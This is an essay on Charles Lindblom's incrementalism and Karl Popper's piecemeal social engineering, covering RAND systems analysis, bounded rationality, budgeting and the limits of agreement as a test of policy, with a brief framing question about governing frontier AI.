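# Disjointed incrementalism and partisan mutual adjustment, and how far they apply to governing frontier AI

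## What are comprehensive planning and incrementalism?

Comprehensive planning and incrementalism are two ways for a government to choose a policy. A comprehensive planner ranks all the goals, lists all the options, traces all the consequences of each and picks the best. An incrementalist starts from the current policy, compares a few small departures from it, adopts one and expects to correct it before long. Political scientists call the planner's ideal "synoptic analysis". The American political economist Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) called it the "rational-comprehensive" or "root" method and spent much of the 1950s and 1960s arguing against it.

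Lindblom and his co-authors held that policymakers do better by comparing increments, meaning small departures from existing policy, than by seeking a complete optimal design. They also held that bargaining among many partisans can coordinate policy and correct errors better than a central planner can. A partisan here is any participant who pursues its own view of good policy, whether selfish or public-spirited. Lindblom worked out these ideas on subjects such as inflation, taxes and highways. Whether they apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is a newer and probably harder question, because some errors there might be impossible to correct.

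### The postwar faith in analysis

The Second World War gave the armed forces radar, long-range rockets and other new weapons, but commanders had only a vague idea of how best to use them. According to American Heritage, scientists worked out methods for deciding how to use them, and this work became a new field that the British called operational research and Americans came to call operations research.

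After the war the US Air Force kept some of this talent at work through Project RAND, which became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948. There the narrow wartime studies grew into systems analysis, which Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, define as a systematic comparison of possible courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. In the early 1950s Edwin Paxson led what they regard as its first major application, a study of strategic bombing whose recommendations included decoys to hide bombers from enemy defenders. The study needed more computing power than anyone then had, which helped push RAND to build its own computer. A later study, led by Albert Wohlstetter, examined where to base the bombers so that enough would survive an attack.

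*How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (2019), a recollection by the official who ran systems analysis at the Pentagon in the later 1960s, describes how the method then moved into government. In 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara made Charles Hitch, RAND's chief economist, the department's comptroller. Hitch's budgeting system tied strategies to forces and forces to money. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson directed every department in the executive branch to set up a similar office. Lindblom published his best-known attack on comprehensive analysis in 1959, before its greatest official success.

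The practitioners were more modest than their reputation suggests. Fisher and Walker concede that typical studies of the 1950s and early 1960s handled political, organisational and distributional effects poorly, and often left them out. Hitch had said much the same in 1957, in a passage Lindblom quoted in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961). In Hitch's experience, operations research was good at solving lower-level problems, but its competence fell by an order of magnitude with each higher level of decision. A simple model could capture most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but any model of a major foreign-policy decision could represent only an almost trivial share of reality.

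### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon had already given a general reason to doubt comprehensive planning. Standard economic theory assumed an entrepreneur who knew everything relevant and maximised profit. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon replaced this figure with a group of cooperating decision-makers who cannot know all the consequences of what they do. They therefore settle for a satisfactory option instead of the best one, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained when it announced Simon's Nobel prize in *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978). Simon called this satisficing. For example, a homeowner can satisfice by accepting the first offer above a price fixed in advance, without knowing every offer that might ever arrive, as maximising would require.

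The wider idea is called bounded rationality. In 1955, Simon described the task as replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the environments where they live (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

Lindblom applied this idea to the federal budget, which came to some $70 billion around 1960. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could know even this material well enough to make the thousands of comparisons that a true overview requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps only partly, because somebody still has to fit the parts together, subordinates slant what they report upwards, and each subcommittee acquires its own goals. Lindblom thought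 it quite possible that attempting a more complete review would make decisions worse, because it would overtax people who were already stretched.

Unlike Simon's homeowner, the people who must decide in government also disagree about what they want, and elections do not settle the matter. A voter who backs a candidate may dislike that candidate's foreign policy, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People sometimes disagree even about what counts as a goal. One legislator may want a tax cut for its own sake, while another sees it as one of several ways to reach full employment. A faster computer would help with the 2,000 pages, but it could not settle which legislator had the right objective, and the root method cannot begin without an objective.

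### Root and branch

Lindblom (1959) began *The Science of "Muddling Through"* by imagining two ways an administrator could make policy on inflation.

On the root method, the administrator begins by ranking the relevant values, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protection of small savings and prevention of a stock market crash. To do this properly, he must find out what the members of society value and how much of one value they would give up for more of another. He then lists every possible policy, from strict central control with no prices or markets to a free market with no public controls. He compares them all using price theory and chooses the one that yields the most value.

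Under the branch method, the administrator starts with a fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, and perhaps one or two others that complicate it, such as full employment. He disregards most other values and doesn't rank the few he keeps. He considers a few policies, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and judges them largely by the results of similar small steps governments have taken before. One policy might steady prices but put some jobs at risk, while another might do the reverse. In choosing between them, he also decides, for now, how much unemployment to accept for stable prices. He repeats the process after he has seen the results and conditions have changed.

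The root and branch methods are named for where the analyst starts. An analyst using the root method goes back to fundamentals each time, while one using the branch method builds outward from the present situation. Lindblom's formal term for the branch method was "successive limited comparisons", but it is better known as "muddling through".

Lindblom argued that an administrator using the branch method does not decide how he feels about inflation and unemployment before looking at policies because most people cannot do this. They cannot say in the abstract how much inflation they would tolerate for a given fall in unemployment. But they can choose between two policies that offer different amounts of each, and they learn something about their own preferences by choosing. Shoppers, similarly, do not work out a complete schedule of preferences between apples and oranges before going to buy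 fruit.

Lindblom drew five contrasts between the methods, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary, lists in full. In condensed form they are:

| Point of contrast | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The analyst clarifies objectives first and then studies policies | The analyst chooses values and policies together |
| Means and ends | The analyst fixes the ends, then looks for means | Means and ends are not distinct, so means-end analysis is often of little use |
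| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the desired ends | Analysts agree on the policy, whatever each wants it for |
| Scope | The analysis covers every important factor | The analyst neglects important outcomes, options and values |
| Theory | The analyst often relies on it heavily | A succession of comparisons largely takes its place |

Agreement is an unreliable test of a policy's quality because people can agree when they share a blind spot. The test does have a practical advantage, since legislators can agree on a sales tax while wanting it for quite different reasons. But Lindblom himself observed that budget-makers often reach agreement through common ideology, prejudice or ignorance, "when they all miss the same relevant issues". He was criticizing the claim that budgeting rests on thorough scrutiny, but his observation is equally a reason to doubt that agreement shows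 a policy is sound.

The row on scope looks even worse, because the analyst leaves out things that matter. Lindblom's defence was that somebody else will attend to them. If the administrator working on inflation forgets small savers, for instance, the savings banks or a legislator with thrifty constituents may well complain. *Assessing incrementalism* summarises the 1959 argument as saying that every important value has a watchdog, and quotes Lindblom's conclusion that bargaining among these watchdogs can often take account of more of a society's values than an analyst who tries to think of everything. The case for a narrow analysis therefore depends on the political system around the analyst, and it fails for any value that has no watchdog.

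### Lindblom and his co-authors

Lindblom came to these questions from economics, where he was not very comfortable. According to *In Memoriam* (2018), the American Political Science Association's obituary, he grew up in Turlock, California, where his family's grocery store went bankrupt in the Depression. He studied at Stanford and Chicago, then taught at the University of Minnesota. His interest in market socialism alarmed colleagues there, and the university eventually "fired" him, in his own word. At Yale, the economists warned him that he had little chance of tenure. The political scientists gave him a joint post instead, and he stayed until he retired in 1987.

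Lindblom wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) with Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist who became a leading theorist of pluralism, the view that policy in a democracy results from competition among many groups, none of which dominates. The book compared markets, hierarchies, bargaining and elected government as ways to coordinate a society. Lindblom later wrote *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), the fullest statement of the incremental method of analysis, with the philosopher David Braybrooke.

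Lindblom placed himself in the pluralist tradition, but while other pluralists asked whether competition among groups guards against concentrated power, he asked whether it helps a society choose rationally. In the 1970s he broke with the pluralist belief that no group dominates, because he had come to think that business holds a privileged position.

### Three meanings of incrementalism

Readers soon used "incrementalism" to mean three different things, which Lindblom distinguished in a second article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979).

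- *Incremental politics* is political change by small steps, whatever analysis lies behind it.
- *Disjointed incrementalism* is a method of analysis, a set of mutually supporting simplifications such as looking at only a few familiar options and spreading the work over many people.
- *Partisan mutual adjustment* is coordination that arises as partisans bargain with, persuade, anticipate and react to one another, with no central coordinator.

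Small steps, limited analysis and bargaining among partisans often occur together, but none of them requires the others. A finance ministry might study every conceivable tax system for years and then recommend raising one rate by one point, which would be a small step based on nearly comprehensive analysis. An autocrat can change policy by small steps without bargaining with anyone. Partisans can also bargain and agree on a very large change, as the delegates who wrote the United States Constitution did in 1787. The merits of bargaining therefore have to be judged separately from the merits of small steps.

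The size of a policy change is also a matter of degree. A quarter-point change in an interest rate is clearly an increment and abolishing money clearly is not, but there is no natural cutoff between them. Anyone trying to show that policy changes incrementally has to say how small a change must be to count as an increment.

### Description and advice

Lindblom offered each of the three both as a description of what governments do and as advice about what they should do, and he moved quickly between the two. In the 1961 paper he calls the incremental method the most common approach to public policy, then argues that, to the extent that incrementalism and mutual adjustment are defensible, the standard rules for good budgeting don't hold as general rules.

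Lindblom began with thirteen facts about federal taxing and spending. For example, Congress did not systematically weigh a programme's costs against its benefits, and it never enacted the budget as a whole. Economists saw such facts as defects. Lindblom answered that they had not shown any bad results, only that Congress did not behave as a rational problem-solver is supposed to, and that their picture of rational problem-solving came from much smaller and simpler problems.

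It is fair to reply that departing from the textbook does not prove a practice bad, but universal use does not prove it good either. If researchers found that most agencies' budgets change by only a few per cent a year, that would support the description of politics as incremental. To judge whether the money went to the right places, they would have to compare the results with those of another method. A method might also be excellent even though hardly any government follows it. Lindblom recognised the difference between describing a method and showing that it works well, at least for mutual adjustment. He called his claims about its merits "hypotheses" and asked for studies comparing it with central coordination to find out when each is superior.

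In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015), a political economist at Stanford, separates Lindblom's negative case against the synoptic method from his positive case for using incrementalism instead. The failure of one method does not establish the success of the other. Bendor finds that the evidence behind the negative case, on the limits of individual minds and the effects of conflicting preferences, has grown stronger since 1959. The record of the positive case is mixed. Disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a single coherent strategy, even though the 1959 article had drawn more than 8,000 citations by 2014. Its main parts (searching near the current position, adapting repeatedly and using many minds) are thriving in computer science and operations research, often combined with the optimisation that Lindblom associated with the root method.

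## How does disjointed incrementalism analyse a policy choice?

Searching near the current position, adapting repeatedly and using many minds are only part of disjointed incrementalism. In the 1979 article, Lindblom listed six simplifications:

- The analyst considers only a few options, most of them familiar.
- The analyst works out goals and facts together instead of settling the goals first.
- The analyst looks for ills to remedy more than for ideals to reach.
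- Policymakers try something, look for errors and try again.
- The analyst explores only some of the important consequences of each option.
- Many participants, each with its own point of view, share the analysis.

Braybrooke and Lindblom's *A Strategy of Decision* had divided the method more finely in 1963, into eight features, which the You On AI Encyclopedia lists in its entry on the book. Two of them, adjusting objectives to policies and the "reconstructive" treatment of data, fall under working out goals and facts together. For example, officials who cannot afford to end a housing shortage may settle for shortening the waiting list, and may then conclude from new figures that the real problem is high rents.

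The simplifications support one another. Looking at only a few options is safer if the policy can be revisited next year, and ignoring a consequence is safer if somebody else is studying it.

Lindblom also distinguished disjointed incrementalism from a narrower and a wider kind of analysis. Simple incremental analysis, the narrower kind, uses only the first item on the list. The analyst compares options that differ slightly from current policy, and may study each one exhaustively. Strategic analysis, the wider kind, uses any deliberately chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyse completely. These shortcuts need not involve small steps, so an argument for shortcuts does not by itself support small steps. In the 1961 chapter, Lindblom gave the example of the "bottleneck principle", which the economist E. A. G. Robinson had drawn from wartime planning. If steel is the scarcest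 resource, the planner judges every proposal by how much steel it needs.

### A few familiar options

Suppose a government has ten instruments for managing the economy, such as an interest rate, a sales tax and unemployment benefit, and each has five possible settings. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible packages. An analyst assessing a hundred packages a day would need about 267 years.

Suppose the analyst considers only packages that differ from the current one by one notch on one instrument. Each instrument can go up or down, so there are at most 20 such packages, and fewer if some instruments are already at their highest or lowest setting. The analyst could compare them all in a morning.

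Small moves can eventually take policy far from its starting point. The two most distant packages are 40 notches apart (ten instruments, four notches each), so a government could get from one to the other in 40 moves, and its analysts would compare at most 800 neighbouring packages along the way. But this works only if each move looks like an improvement when the government makes it. Otherwise the government can get stuck at a package that is better than all its neighbours but much worse than a more distant one.

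Each comparison also becomes easier, because the analyst needs to study only how the options differ. Lindblom's 1959 article illustrates this with juvenile delinquency. Comparing every possible policy would require a theory that could predict how schools, housing, jobs and policing together affect delinquency, and nobody had one. An official choosing between two juvenile court procedures needs much less theory and can look at what happened after similar changes in the past.

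Economic theory was not precise enough to predict the effects of restricting business mergers, which administrators needed to know. It could show that an economy without money or prices would misallocate resources, but no administrator was considering abolishing either. Lindblom made a partial exception for monetary policy, where the theory was better.

He gave another reason for ignoring distant options, which is that they are politically impossible and so irrelevant. I find this reason weaker.

 

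Political feasibility depends partly on which options people have studied, so an option that no analyst takes seriously is likely to stay politically impossible. By 1979 Lindblom accepted that analysts need to supplement incremental analysis with speculative and even utopian thinking about where policy might go.

### Goals and facts together

Suppose the analyst quickly rules out all but two of the 20 neighbours. The analyst expects Package A to give 3 per cent inflation and 6 per cent unemployment, and Package B to give 4 per cent inflation and 5.5 per cent unemployment. As far as the analyst can tell, the two packages are the same in every other way.

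To choose between them, the analyst need only decide whether, at current levels, half a point less unemployment is worth one more point of inflation. Lindblom called this comparing values at the margin. It does not require knowing how much stable prices matter compared with clean rivers, or how much inflation would be intolerable.

The choice also shows something about how the analyst weighs unemployment against inflation. Let U be the value of a one-point cut in unemployment and P the value of a one-point cut in inflation. Choosing B means that 0.5U is greater than P, so U is more than twice P. Next year another package might offer a further half-point cut in unemployment for two more points of inflation. If the analyst turns it down, 0.5U is less than 2P, so U is less than four times P. Together, the two choices show that U is between two and four times P, if the analyst's values have not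 changed.

Lindblom expected a policymaker's values to change. He compared the policymaker to a car buyer who may not think about a car's looks until choosing between two models.

The Harvard economist Abram Bergson, in a comment published with Lindblom's chapter, doubted that this saves as much as it seems to. Even a modest government action affects how much firms produce of many goods and which households get them. Anyone comparing A with B has to decide whether market prices are the right measure of those goods' value, and how to weigh one household's gain against another's loss. Making those decisions already involves roughly the same commitments a welfare economist makes.

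Bergson's objection applies to the example above. A and B seem to differ in only two numbers because those numbers add up effects on millions of people, and savers and the unemployed would weigh those effects differently. The analyst can still avoid ranking every possible state of society, but will need some principles that carry over from one choice to the next.

### Ills before ideals

Officials don't need a theory of the ideal housing system to see that people are sleeping in the street. People who disagree about the ideal system may still agree that something should be done about homelessness. Starting from ills rather than from an ideal therefore reduces both analysis and argument. Karl Popper also defended it on moral grounds.

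Analysts risk focusing on problems that are already visible and overlooking dangers that have not yet hurt anybody, or opportunities that nobody has taken. Dealing with complaints one at a time can also leave their cause unaddressed, as when a city adds shelter beds every winter but never examines why rents are rising.

Lindblom denied that the method has to neglect the long run, since an analyst can just as well leave out short-run considerations. This is true of omission in general, but an analyst looking for present ills will tend to leave out the distant future.

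### Repeated trials

Lindblom expected every policy to fall short of its aims and to have some unwelcome side effects. The 1959 article gives four reasons why a series of small changes should nevertheless avoid serious lasting mistakes. Policymakers know something about the next step because they have taken similar ones before. They do not have to predict the results of a big jump, because they can always follow one step with another. Each new step lets them test the prediction behind the last one. They can often correct an error sooner than if they made large changes many years apart.

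Suppose the government adopts Package B and unemployment falls to 5.8 per cent instead of the expected 5.5. The analysts have some evidence that the change creates fewer jobs than they thought, and the government can reverse it.

The result of a small policy change may not be very good evidence. If unemployment often moves by 0.3 points for unrelated reasons, analysts cannot tell whether a disappointing month reflects the policy. A bigger change would have produced a clearer signal, so small steps do less harm when they fail but are also harder to learn from. Trials are even less useful when the effects take decades to appear or nobody can undo the step.

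### Leaving out consequences and sharing the work

In the 1950s the US government paid farmers to take land out of cultivation under a programme called the soil bank. Lindblom used it to show that a policy's consequences multiply too quickly for any official to trace them all. The programme might change farm incomes, which might change how many people move to cities. That migration might loosen family ties and create new demands on social security, which might in turn affect taxes. The programme might also change crop prices abroad and so affect American rivalry with the Soviet Union.

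Lindblom pointed out to economists in the 1961 chapter that every policy analyst leaves out something important. An economist studying more generous unemployment benefits, for instance, typically leaves it to psychologists to find out whether people will malinger.

Lindblom's main example was a large highway programme. The president and some advisers want it for national defence, economic development and less congestion. They ignore its effects on toll roads, each state's share of federal money, road deaths, people's homes and much else. When the programme reaches Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities press for changes and get them. Other groups wait, then lobby the officials who carry it out. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church, which they can do without ever connecting the lower attendance with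 the highways.

When the analysis is spread over many people in this way, nobody has to understand the whole programme, but some people will find out too late. Lindblom admitted that one agency might destroy something of value before another could act to protect it, or despite the other's efforts. A protest ten years later would do little to help a family whose home stood in the path of the highway. People who, like the churchmen, do not know the cause of a problem may also pick an expensive or useless remedy.

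Bergson suspected that officials who neglect a consideration because they trust others to weigh it would often be disappointed. How often this happens depends on who takes part and how much power they have, which the highway story cannot show.

### Agreement as the test of a good policy

A planner who has fixed the objectives in advance can test a policy by asking whether it achieves them. An incrementalist chooses goals and policies together, so has no independent standard to test a policy against. On Lindblom's account, a critic must therefore name another policy and argue that it is better. When administrators disagree about values, the only workable test is whether they agree on the policy.

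Lindblom gave the example of old age insurance, which Congress kept agreeing to extend. One explanation was that liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions. If so, asking them to agree on the purpose as well would only have caused conflict. Labour mediators likewise reported that the two sides in a dispute could accept a specific settlement even though they could not agree on the criteria for a fair one.

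Lindblom defended agreement as the test of a good policy by arguing that objectives have no ultimate validity except that people agree on them, so the root method rests on agreement too. The root method requires more agreement, because people must agree on what counts as an objective and on which objectives to pursue, whereas on the branch method they need only agree on what to do.

This is a good answer when people disagree about values, but it does not help when they are wrong about facts. If extending old age insurance had no effect on union demands, the conservatives would have agreed to a policy that did nothing for them.

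In 1961 Lindblom partly met this objection by adding that voluntary agreement is a sufficient test only when each partisan has worked out the costs from its own limited point of view. He compared this to how economists often approve of a market's allocation of goods without inspecting it, because buyers had open opportunities to compare and choose. Lindblom conceded that nobody could yet say which political processes deserve the same trust, which leaves the test incomplete.

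Some of the people a policy affects also have no way to agree to it. Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association, another commentator on the chapter, wondered how unborn generations could express a preference about programmes that will affect them. He thought analysts still need some idea of the general interest, even though people disagree about what it is.

The test is also less useful when people disagree deeply. In 1959 Lindblom could say that both American parties favoured full employment and unemployment compensation and differed only over details. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that the method assumed a strong consensus on values which no longer exists. Without that consensus, the parties may fail to agree on any change, and current policy then continues even though nobody has agreed that it is good.

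### The budget and the "obvious" rules of rationality

Most advice about budgeting in Lindblom's day contradicted this approach. In the 1961 chapter, he drew a list of rules from *The Budgetary Process in the United States* (1955), by the economist Arthur Smithies. Under these rules, governments should define their objectives as clearly as possible, appraise the costs and benefits of each expenditure, and delay final decisions until they can consider every claim on the budget, and the legislature should review the budget as a whole.

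Lindblom replied that everyday experience is enough to show that a hammer drives spikes better than a milk bottle, but not how a legislature should divide a federal budget.

For example, economists wanted Congress to set up formal machinery to coordinate taxes with spending, because a surplus or deficit affects the whole economy. Lindblom replied that Congress usually knew when there was a deficit, and that deficits probably reflected members' views on fiscal policy and the pressures they were under, rather than chance. New machinery would help only if it changed those views or pressures, and its advocates had not shown that it would.

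Lindblom was just as doubtful about choosing between defence and welfare by comparing their total budgets. Someone weighing a slightly larger defence budget against a 10 per cent rise in welfare spending may feel that they are thinking, but they have very little to reason about. He recommended comparing one specific new military programme with one specific new welfare programme and letting the totals follow from such choices.

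This led him to suggest a radical change, even though he defended small steps. The president should perhaps stop using a comprehensive budget to recommend spending to Congress. Congress would instead pass many limited appropriations throughout the year, renew many programmes automatically, and keep an up-to-date budget document for reference.

Automatic renewal would save a great deal of work, but it would also protect a failing programme until someone chose to reopen it. Lindblom granted that a government that wants to keep employment stable would have to adjust total spending and revenue systematically, though he doubted that it needed new formal machinery to do so. He called himself an agnostic about most budgetary rules. The chapter gives good reasons not to treat Smithies's rules as self-evident, but no evidence that Congress would spend money better without them.

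### Accidental and deliberate incompleteness

Lindblom's broadest defence of the method, in 1979, was that nobody can complete a synoptic analysis of a complex problem. People who attempt one leave things out, often by accident, and he thought it better to do so deliberately. By then he also claimed that most policy problems leave no alternative to disjointed incrementalism, and *Lindblom's lament*, a later article in *Policy and Society*, finds "some justification" for that claim.

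The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Lindblom had admitted in 1961 that some of an incrementalist's omissions look arbitrary or random and that others come from ignorance. Analysts can't deliberately leave out a consequence they have never thought of. In the example with ten instruments, the analyst knows that the search skipped 9,765,604 packages, all except the current one and its 20 neighbours. But the analyst doesn't know how many consequences the study of those 20 missed.

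Comprehensive analysts can also leave things out on purpose. Hitch was open about the limits of operations research, and a study that states its own limits as openly is a form of strategic analysis. RAND's *A Strategy for Decision*, a review of Braybrooke and Lindblom's book, even commended the book for explaining the reasoning behind real-world decisions. The 1979 defence is therefore a strong argument for choosing shortcuts carefully, but it does not show that small departures from current policy are the best shortcut.

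The position Lindblom attacked had some defenders, although some critics object that nobody holds it. Banfield (1959), in *Ends and Means in Planning*, held that a rational plan must take all consequences into account, and Smithies's rules were practical advice in the same spirit. But few people thought anybody could follow such advice exactly. Bergson, for example, said that officials need not have a textbook ranking of all social states in mind, and could often rely on common-sense principles such as valuing goods at their market prices.

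Lindblom argued, I think rightly, that complete analysis is an unreachable ideal, and that trying to get as close to it as possible gives analysts no guidance about what to leave out.

A study can become more misleading as it becomes more complete. Suppose a highway's benefits and costs are about equal, and an analyst has counted half of each. If the analyst then adds the rest of the benefits but not the rest of the costs, the study is more complete, but the highway looks far better than it is.

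The ideal can still serve as a checklist. An analyst who has compared 20 packages by their effects on inflation and unemployment can go through the goals and consequences the comparison left out and check whether anyone else is looking after them.

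## Why did Popper prefer fighting concrete evils to building an ideal society?

Lindblom told analysts to look for ills to remedy largely because it makes their work easier. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, had given similar advice almost twenty years earlier, but mainly because he worried about tyranny. He developed the idea in New Zealand while writing *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he called his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

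In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. A utopian social engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds the whole of society to match it. A piecemeal social engineer looks for the worst evils and changes one institution at a time to reduce them. Popper had discussed much the same ideas in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*.

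The lecture begins with the case for utopian engineering. On this view, rational action needs an aim, and intermediate aims are worth pursuing only if they lead to the ultimate one, so a rational politician must decide what the ideal state looks like before doing anything else. This is Lindblom's root method applied to a whole society. Popper found the argument attractive and thought its appeal made it more dangerous.

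### Why wholesale change teaches so little

Suppose a revolutionary government changes ten institutions in one year, including the courts, the banks and the farms, and average incomes fall by 5 per cent. If the effects of the ten changes (e₁ to e₁₀, in percentage points) simply add up, then

e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀ = −5.

Infinitely many sets of ten numbers fit this equation. Perhaps the new banks subtracted 8 points, the new courts added 3 and the rest did nothing, or perhaps all ten did a little harm, so the government cannot tell which changes to keep. If it had changed one institution a year, and nothing else had changed, it would have had a separate result for each.

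According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper concluded that nobody can trace the results of such an upheaval to particular measures. He also expected bigger changes to bring more surprises, which would force the planners to improvise. He called the outcome "unplanned planning".

Utopians replied that small experiments are unrealistic, because trying socialism in one village teaches people little about socialism in a country. Popper agreed about the village, but thought the utopians were wrong to assume that an experiment must remake a whole society, however small. A government can instead change a single institution while ordinary life continues, for example by introducing a new tax or a penal reform. Popper used the term "social experiment" so broadly that it included opening a shop.

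They also pointed out that engineers plan entire factories in advance. Popper answered that engineers can do this only because they have already made many mistakes on models and in older factories. Large-scale planning works only within the range of that experience. His objection is therefore weaker when other countries have already tried the changes. A country that joins the European Union, for example, adopts many laws at once, but the existing members have lived under them for years.

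Changing many things at once is also less of a problem when there are many places to compare. If fifty provinces each adopted a different mix of the ten reforms, statisticians could estimate each reform's effect, but after a national revolution they would have only one case to study.

### The claims of people who suffer

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, Popper proposed a rule for telling acceptable reforms from utopian ones, which was that reformers should work to eliminate concrete evils rather than to realise abstract goods. For instance, a government should fight poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. It should leave the pursuit of happiness to private effort.

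Popper's reasoning was partly practical. People who are poor or unemployed can say what is wrong, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them. Nobody has lived in the ideal society, so people arguing about it have much less experience to draw on.

He also argued, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person in pain has a direct claim on our help, whereas nobody has a comparable duty to make a contented person happier. He thought that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain, and that planners may not make one generation miserable to secure lasting happiness for later ones. If they may sacrifice this generation because it will soon pass, they may sacrifice the next one for the same reason.

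The practical claim is true of many evils, but people often disagree about what counts as one. In the dispute over abortion, both sides believe they are fighting a concrete evil. People who agree that poverty is terrible may still disagree about whether it is more urgent than crime, and about who should pay for a minimum income. Popper's comparison can hold despite these disagreements, since agreeing on an ideal society would be harder, but a piecemeal reformer should expect plenty of conflict.

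### Blueprints and the loss of criticism

Popper thought that even a benevolent planner with a blueprint would end up ruling badly. Rebuilding a whole society requires a strong central authority and disrupts many people's lives for years, so the planner has to ignore many complaints to get anything finished. But a government that silences unreasonable complaints will silence reasonable ones too, and then it cannot find out whether its measures are working.

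Planners also lack information that only the population has. Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that "it is easy to centralize power but impossible to centralize all the knowledge" spread over many minds (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 860*, 2014). Planners therefore try to make people more alike through education and propaganda, which makes it even harder to learn what anyone really thinks. When people do not fit the new institutions, planners try to change the people. They can then blame every failure on citizens who have not yet adapted, so no result can count against the plan.

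A blueprint also takes longer to carry out than its designers are likely to stay in power, and their successors may want a different society. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new goal. Lindblom's policymakers change their minds too, but each step they take is supposed to be worthwhile on its own. The sacrifices a utopian demands are worthwhile only if later rulers complete the plan, so the utopian has a reason to suppress rival ideals.

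*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) identifies three assumptions behind Popper's argument that utopianism leads to violence: people hold different ideals, the ideals conflict, and rational argument cannot settle the conflict. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Popper said that argument can be "extremely helpful" in choosing aims, although it cannot prove that one aim is right. The same assumption also applies to piecemeal reform, since science cannot prove which evil is the most urgent either. The piecemeal reformer differs from the utopian because he can accept a compromise and reopen the question after the next election, while the utopian needs everyone to keep the same aim for decades.

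### How large a piecemeal reform can be

A piecemeal reform need not be small. Popper's examples included health insurance, arbitration courts and changes to education. The Knowt notes also list constitutional reform, and say that piecemeal methods may eventually alter a society's class structure. Popper did not object to ambitious ideals as such, and thought an international police force was quite achievable.

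A government that creates national health insurance from nothing is therefore doing piecemeal engineering, though the change is hardly an increment in Lindblom's sense. Popper's reformer has one advantage here, because a big change to one institution can produce a result that is large enough to notice and can be traced to its cause.

Popper said that when a blueprint for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". That is often true, but a mistake in just one institution can still do great harm. A badly designed central bank, for example, could cause a depression.

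It is also hard to tell whether a reform is piecemeal or utopian while it is under way, and even Popper misjudged one case. The collectivisation of Soviet agriculture looks like a clear example of utopian engineering. Farm output collapsed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the deaths at about 10 million. Yet it reports that while Popper was writing the two books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The full horrors were not yet widely known, and he later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

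### Popper's reformer and Lindblom's partisans

Popper modelled reform on science. The reformer has a hypothesis about what a change will do, tries it, looks for mistakes and adjusts, so someone has to understand the reform well enough to know what would count as failure, which Lindblom's partisans don't need to do.

Suppose a city redraws its bus routes. A transport department following Popper predicts that journeys will get shorter, measures them, and restores the old routes if the prediction was wrong. In Lindblom's version, shopkeepers complain about lost customers, patients complain that they cannot reach the hospital, and the council adjusts the routes until the protests die down, without anyone working out the overall effect.

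The department may learn something that other cities can use, but it might never have thought to measure journeys to the hospital. The partisans can reveal harms that no official anticipated, provided the people affected know what is happening and have some influence. The two methods can work together. Popper also relied on complaints, and he thought a benevolent dictator fails largely because nobody dares to complain.

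Popper and Lindblom differ more sharply about responsibility. Popper thought the main job of voters was to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. He preferred two-party systems to coalition governments because voters can more easily see which party to blame. This extends his argument about tracing effects to causes from reforms to governments. Bargaining among many partisans can make blame very hard to assign, because the final policy may be one that none of them proposed.

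### Can piecemeal reform deal with a bad system?

Radical critics argue that some evils come from a whole system, so repairing one institution leaves the cause in place. Popper could reply that a series of reforms can change a system, and that anyone who wants to replace it still needs evidence that the replacement would be better.

This reply fails when reforms work only in combination. Suppose a country has state monopolies and fixed prices. If the government frees prices but keeps the monopolies, they may simply charge more. If it allows competitors but keeps prices fixed, the new firms may be unable to cover their costs. A reformer who tested each change separately would reject both, even if they would work well together. Ten institutions form 45 pairs, and changing one institution at a time can miss an interaction in any of them. It would be more sensible to change as few institutions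 at once as the hypothesis requires, and to accept that the results will be harder to interpret.

Removing one evil can also entrench another. During the Second World War the United States controlled wages to hold down inflation, but let employers offer health insurance instead of higher pay. Tax rules later favoured this arrangement, and many people came to depend on their jobs for insurance, which gave them a reason to resist changing the system. In a much later debate over health care, the Heritage Foundation's *Risking Big Changes with Small Reforms* warned that even a pared-down bill could reshape the system in ways many lawmakers did not foresee.

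Popper expected every reform to have unwelcome side effects, so he wanted reformers to keep adjusting. But he warned that powerful interests attach themselves to a utopian experiment and resist admitting that it has failed. The insurance example suggests that this can happen with a modest reform too, so a reformer should ask in advance who would defend the reform if it failed.

Piecemeal trials also lack proper controls. Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack*, a hostile essay, disputes Popper's view that experiments work in much the same way on societies as on nature. If a recession begins in the same year as a new tax, a simple comparison of before and after will mislead. A government can reduce this problem by introducing the tax first in districts chosen by lottery, but it could hardly do that with an entire social order.

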